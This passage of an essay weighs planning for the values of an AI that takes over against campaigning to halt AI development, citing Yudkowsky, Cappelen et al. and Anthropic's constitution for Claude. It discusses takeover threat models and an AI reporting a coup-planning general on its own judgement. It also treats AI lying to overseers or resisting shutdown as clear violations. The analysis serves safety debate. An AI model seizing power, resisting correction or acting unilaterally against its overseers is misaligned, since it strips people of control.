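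The campaigner's argument for waiting until there is more time is a good reason to postpone much of what people propose to do about advanced AI. How humans should share the wealth it creates, or govern settlements in space, matters chiefly if humans keep control, and a long halt would leave decades to decide. A deep pessimist should probably put such questions off. But good successors matter only if the halt fails, and nobody can change the AI's values after it has taken over. If the halt might fail, somebody should work on those values before a takeover.

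That doesn't quite show that the work must start today. Planners could wait to start until a halt had clearly failed but before any takeover, though that interval might be short. Some pessimists expect only a few months between AI that could help a government seize power and AI that could seize it alone, and philosophers are unlikely to make much progress on machine consciousness in that time. On the other hand, nobody can choose between training methods for a model that doesn't exist yet. A reasonable compromise would be to start now on the questions that will take long to answer, and keep the field small but able to grow quickly.

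### Where the next worker should go

Campaigning for a halt can't be postponed either, so someone who could do that or work on successors has to compare the two. Suppose, as before, that a future under human control is worth 1 and a future after a takeover is worth u = 0.1. Suppose also that one more person campaigning for a halt would raise the chance of keeping control by 0.0001, and that the same person working on successors would instead raise u by 0.0002.

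Campaigning is then worth 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. Successor planning has value only if humanity loses control, so it is worth 0.0002 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of keeping control. It is worth more than campaigning when p is below 0.55. At p = 0.05 it is worth 0.00019, about twice as much as campaigning, and at p = 0.9 it is worth 0.00002, less than a quarter as much.

These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the extra worker could raise the value of a takeover by only 0.00008, campaigning would be better at every p.

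The example also assumes that a campaigner adds the same amount to the chance of control however likely a halt is, which may be wrong. If the obstacles are hard to overcome, each campaigner might multiply the odds of keeping control by a fixed factor, which hardly changes the probability when it is close to 0 or 1. Or each might remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, as would happen if there were many routes to disaster and each campaigner closed a few. The table compares the value of one more worker, in millionths, under these assumptions. All three assume that a campaigner adds 0.0001 to the chance of control when p is 50%.

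| Work | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor planning | 190 | 100 | 20 |
| Campaigning, same effect at every p | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Campaigning, fixed change in the odds | 17 | 90 | 32 |
| Campaigning, fixed share of remaining risk | 171 | 90 | 18 |

At p = 5%, successor planning is worth eleven times as much as campaigning if the obstacles are stubborn, but barely more if each campaigner removes a share of the risk. So a pessimist has to explain why p is low, not just claim that it is. Another campaigner will probably achieve little if governments understand the danger and refuse to stop, but could achieve a great deal if p is low because hardly anybody has asked them to stop.

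The table applies only to the next worker, and the thousandth successor planner will presumably contribute less than the first. A pessimist who puts p at 5% and thinks a campaigner has the same effect at every p should prefer successor planning only until an extra planner adds less than about 0.000095 to the value of a takeover, a little under half of the original figure. After that, she should want the next person to campaign. A deep pessimist with plausible beliefs will therefore usually want some people on each job.

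### "Death with Dignity"

Pessimism as deep as any successor planner's can also lead someone to work only on prevention. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. According to a later clarification that he endorsed, only the title and one of the answers were jokes. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes his view that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He still wanted people to do whatever would most increase the log odds of survival, which he called dying with dignity.

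On this measure, every doubling of the odds of survival counts equally. Moving them from 1:99 to 2:99 earns as much dignity as moving them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point and the second by about seventeen.

*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains why anyone would want such a measure. People who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even when some action would give them the best chance available. An alignment researcher in this position might lie in bed depressed, or take a highly paid job at a technology company and spend the money on short-term pleasures. Dignity gives him a goal he can still achieve. It mainly affects whether he works on the problem at all, and seldom changes which prevention project he should choose, because anything that raises the log odds also raises the probability.

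*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the phrase "die with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and proposes "play to your outs" instead. The phrase comes from card games, where it means that a losing player works out which cards could still save her and plays as though she will draw one of them.

In his post, Yudkowsky warns about plans of roughly this kind. He thought that people who make one comforting but unlikely assumption usually make more, and end up working on the problems of an imaginary world. Successor planners could easily do this by assuming both that researchers will have shaped the values of the AI that takes over and that it will keep those values as it becomes much more powerful. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the work helps in only 9% of takeovers.

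Yudkowsky's measure counts only survival, so a better successor adds nothing to it. This fits his belief that a takeover would leave almost nothing of value. Someone who shares his forecast but not that belief has a reason to care about more than survival, and successor planning may be sensible for her. But she can't claim that pessimism left her no alternative, because Yudkowsky was at least as pessimistic and kept trying to prevent a takeover.

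### The doomed climber

Well-meant precautions can make a disaster worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for some chalk. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because it will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so she may die instead of just breaking a few bones.

They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, because of four premises:

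- AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle. The reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find the faulty premise.

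Successor planning seems less like chalk than like cushions at the foot of the cliff, which don't help the climber get higher. If it really leaves the timing and power of AI unchanged, the third premise is false of it and the argument doesn't apply. Cappelen and colleagues accept something close to this. They say that if we knew an AI would infect Alice with a deadly virus tomorrow, we should certainly develop antivirals. They object to ordinary mitigation only if it encourages people to develop more powerful AI faster.

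They do doubt that mitigation would achieve much against a final catastrophe. Throwing a rock into a pond easily makes a ripple, but cancelling the ripple takes extraordinarily precise movements. This is a good objection to plans for repairing damage after an AI has done it, but it applies less to successor planning, which aims to shape the AI's values before it acts. Their point that safeguards depend on fallible people is harder to answer, because the people who shaped the successor's values would be the same people who had failed to keep control of it.

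Cappelen and colleagues also think mitigation would probably change when failures happen. Suppose the harm from a takeover is proportional to the AI's power, and successor planning makes a takeover at any given level of power 20% less harmful. Planning then does net harm only if it also lets AI become more than 25% more powerful before the takeover. If the harm rises with the square of the AI's power, the threshold is about 12%.

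This could happen in at least two ways. A developer that feels protected may take more risks, which is risk compensation again. Or a better-behaved AI may cause fewer small accidents, so its developer gives it more and more to run, and a final failure comes when it is running nearly everything. Cappelen and his co-authors describe a similar case, in which AI that seems safe attracts extra funding, and the funding brings dangerous AI sooner. Successor planning that makes today's models more pleasant to use could therefore have both effects.

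The argument loses some of its force once AI is powerful enough to take over, because a fall that would already kill a climber is no worse from higher up. Cappelen and his co-authors concede this in a footnote but point out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, by keeping people alive and torturing them. Work on preventing the worst futures would still be useful in that case.

They also mention handles fixed to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. The handles could still be a great idea even though she would climb higher with them. Training an AI to be honest and to dislike cruelty might work the same way, if it made the AI both less likely to seize power and less dangerous if it did.

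### Burning the bridge

A critic could admit that a fallback would be useful and still want to get rid of it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and later books that people can gain in a conflict by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy, knowing the army will have to fight, may withdraw.

In the assurance game described earlier, a government would restrain itself if it thought the chance of others doing so was above 60%. Suppose a better fallback makes losing control less terrible, raising the value of racing from 6 to 6.5 and the threshold to 65%. Two governments that each see a 62% chance that the other will show restraint would halt without the fallback but race with it. If both visibly gave up the fallback, they could halt.

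This works only if each government can see that the other has given up the fallback and can't quietly restore it. That would be hard to arrange, because governments can't retract ideas that philosophers around the world have already read. Inspectors could hardly check that a company wasn't training its models to be kind, and they shouldn't forbid such training anyway, because kindness is also useful in an AI that people control.

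Both governments must also prefer that everyone stops. If each is instead trying to frighten the other out of the race, a government with no fallback has more to fear and is easier to frighten. Kahn wanted fallout shelters partly for this reason. Burning the bridge behind it helps an army that means to stand and fight, but a government would be giving up its fallback to show how much it feared the race, and a rival that wanted to win would welcome that.

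Even in the favourable case, an army that burns its bridge and then loses cannot retreat. By the break-even formula, with p at 5% and the other figures as before, giving up successor planning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of keeping control by more than about two percentage points. A deep pessimist who doubts that anything will move governments has little reason to expect that giving up successor planning will. An individual researcher has even less reason to expect her own choice to move them, because no government is watching whether she keeps a fallback.

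### Ways to lessen the harm

Planners can continue their work with some changes. The easiest, which the carbon tax experiments support, is to say plainly that the work is only for use if prevention fails. Journalists and opponents tend to drop conditions, so it would help to put this one in the title, where it is harder to leave out.

Planners could also seek less publicity by avoiding press releases and podcasts. Politicians would then be less likely to conclude that the experts had given up, and successionists would have fewer respectable people to quote. But keeping the plans secret would be a mistake. The public has a strong claim to know that a company is preparing for the loss of human control, and people who found out from a leak would have good reason to distrust everything else the company said. MIRI regards candour as a good default, partly because it brings neglected ideas into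 political debate. An academic can publish everything without promoting it. A company whose own models might take over should probably announce its plans and what it is doing to make them unnecessary.

Planners can also favour work that would be useful even if humans kept control. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* describes a general planning a coup who tells an AI to create a new regiment of AIs that are loyal to him alone and can break the law. An AI trained only to obey the law complies, because nothing prohibits it from creating other AIs that don't. An AI trained to be a good citizen sees what he is planning, refuses, and reports him. The danger here comes from a human who controls AI, so good character helps even though no AI has escaped human control.

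This makes planning better than campaigning over a wider range of p. If the extra successor planner also raises the value of a future under human control by 0.00005, the threshold for p below which planning is better rises from 0.55 to about 0.73. But these traits also carry a risk. When an AI reports its commander, it acts on its own judgement, and it may have misunderstood him. Training it to refuse instead gets much of the benefit and leaves people with more control.

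Finally, planners can openly support a halt, which directly addresses the worry that governments will read their work as a sign of surrender. Their support is more convincing when they risk or give up something for it. An employee of an AI company who publicly asks her employer to stop is risking her career, and a foundation could promise to match every grant for successor research with a new one for work on a halt. Matching grants would also answer much of the concern about resources, provided that the matching money would not have gone to prevention anyway.

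These measures don't all suit the same people. A researcher who campaigns loudly for a halt will draw attention to her other work, so an obscure philosopher may do better to stay quiet. Silence about a halt is more damaging from companies, which already have public attention.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The nearest thing to successor planning at a leading company is perhaps Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, which it uses in training them. It is not written as a plan for losing control. Anthropic counts a takeover by AI with goals contrary to humanity's among the worst possible catastrophes, and it absolutely forbids Claude to help disempower humanity. But it tries to make Claude good as well as obedient, and a model with good values would probably be a better successor if people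 did lose control of it.

Anthropic hopes that good behaviour will come mainly from Claude's character and judgement. It describes the absolute prohibitions as a "backstop in case our other efforts fail". It asks Claude to put "broad safety", which means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, above ethics. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or escape to avoid correction.

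The reasoning for this order, as Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* gives it, compares four kinds of model:

| | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts oversight** | People lose very little | People can avert disaster |
| **Doesn't accept oversight** | People may well avoid catastrophe, but by luck | Possible catastrophe |

Anthropic mainly treats oversight as protection against bad values. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary, quotes the company's worry that it will fail to give Claude good enough values. Good values do offer some protection if oversight fails, but Anthropic calls this outcome lucky, so it is not relying on it. The constitution does not treat loss of control as settled. Its wording is conditional, it is public, and the traits it describes are useful while humans remain in charge.

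A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* objected more specifically that Anthropic was giving up a clear warning sign in return for approximately no chance of an AI that would lead humanity to a glorious future. The commenter argued that if a company trains an AI only to follow instructions, any failure to cooperate clearly shows that something has gone wrong, and people could agree in advance to stop AI development when they see it. If the AI has complicated goals of its own, a refusal might be a sign of danger or might be intended behavior.

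The objection is right about refusals. Anthropic allows a Claude model to decline a task for moral reasons, so nobody can treat refusal alone as a warning sign. Lying to its overseers or resisting a shutdown would still be a clear violation, and governments could base an agreement on those. But these warnings would come later than the commenter wants, and perhaps too late. Because of this drawback, a developer that expected to keep control might reasonably decide not to give its AI a conscience.

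Anthropic does worse on support for a halt. It calls its decision to build AI a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also admits that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. This is close to the first premise of the prudential argument, but Anthropic is a leading developer, so its own work is one of the reasons powerful AI is coming, and its chief executive opposes a halt.

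Given that Claude exists, it is prudent for Anthropic to give it good values, and a version with worse ones would make hardly anyone safer. This argument does not support the decision to build a more powerful successor, which needs a separate defence. If good results on character tests persuade the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, then its effort to give models good values has created moral hazard by encouraging it to take more risk.
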